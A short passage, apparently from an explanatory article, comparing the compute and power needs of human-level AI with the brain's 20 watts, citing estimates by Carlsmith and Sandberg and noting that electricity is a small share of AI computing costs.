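| 10^21 FLOP/s | 710 MW | 3.4 MW | 210 kW |

If matching human abilities takes 10^21 FLOP/s, ordinary chips would never come close to the brain's 20 watts without better algorithms. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more computation than this.

Sandberg calls the brain "merely a proof of existence" and expects that other systems could do the same mental tasks with far more or far less power than its 20 watts. Evolution was limited to living cells, in organisms that build themselves from the inside, and it selected for survival in particular environments. Sandberg cites a simple model in which the brain loses about 10^11 bits of information a second. Erasing bits at that rate requires less than a billionth of a watt, though he considers this a very weak lower bound on the power needed for thinking.

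Even a 20-watt AI might not be much cheaper to run, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. For AI to become far cheaper everywhere, the hardware would also have to cost much less to make or do much more work, and the brain's low power use doesn't prove that either is possible.
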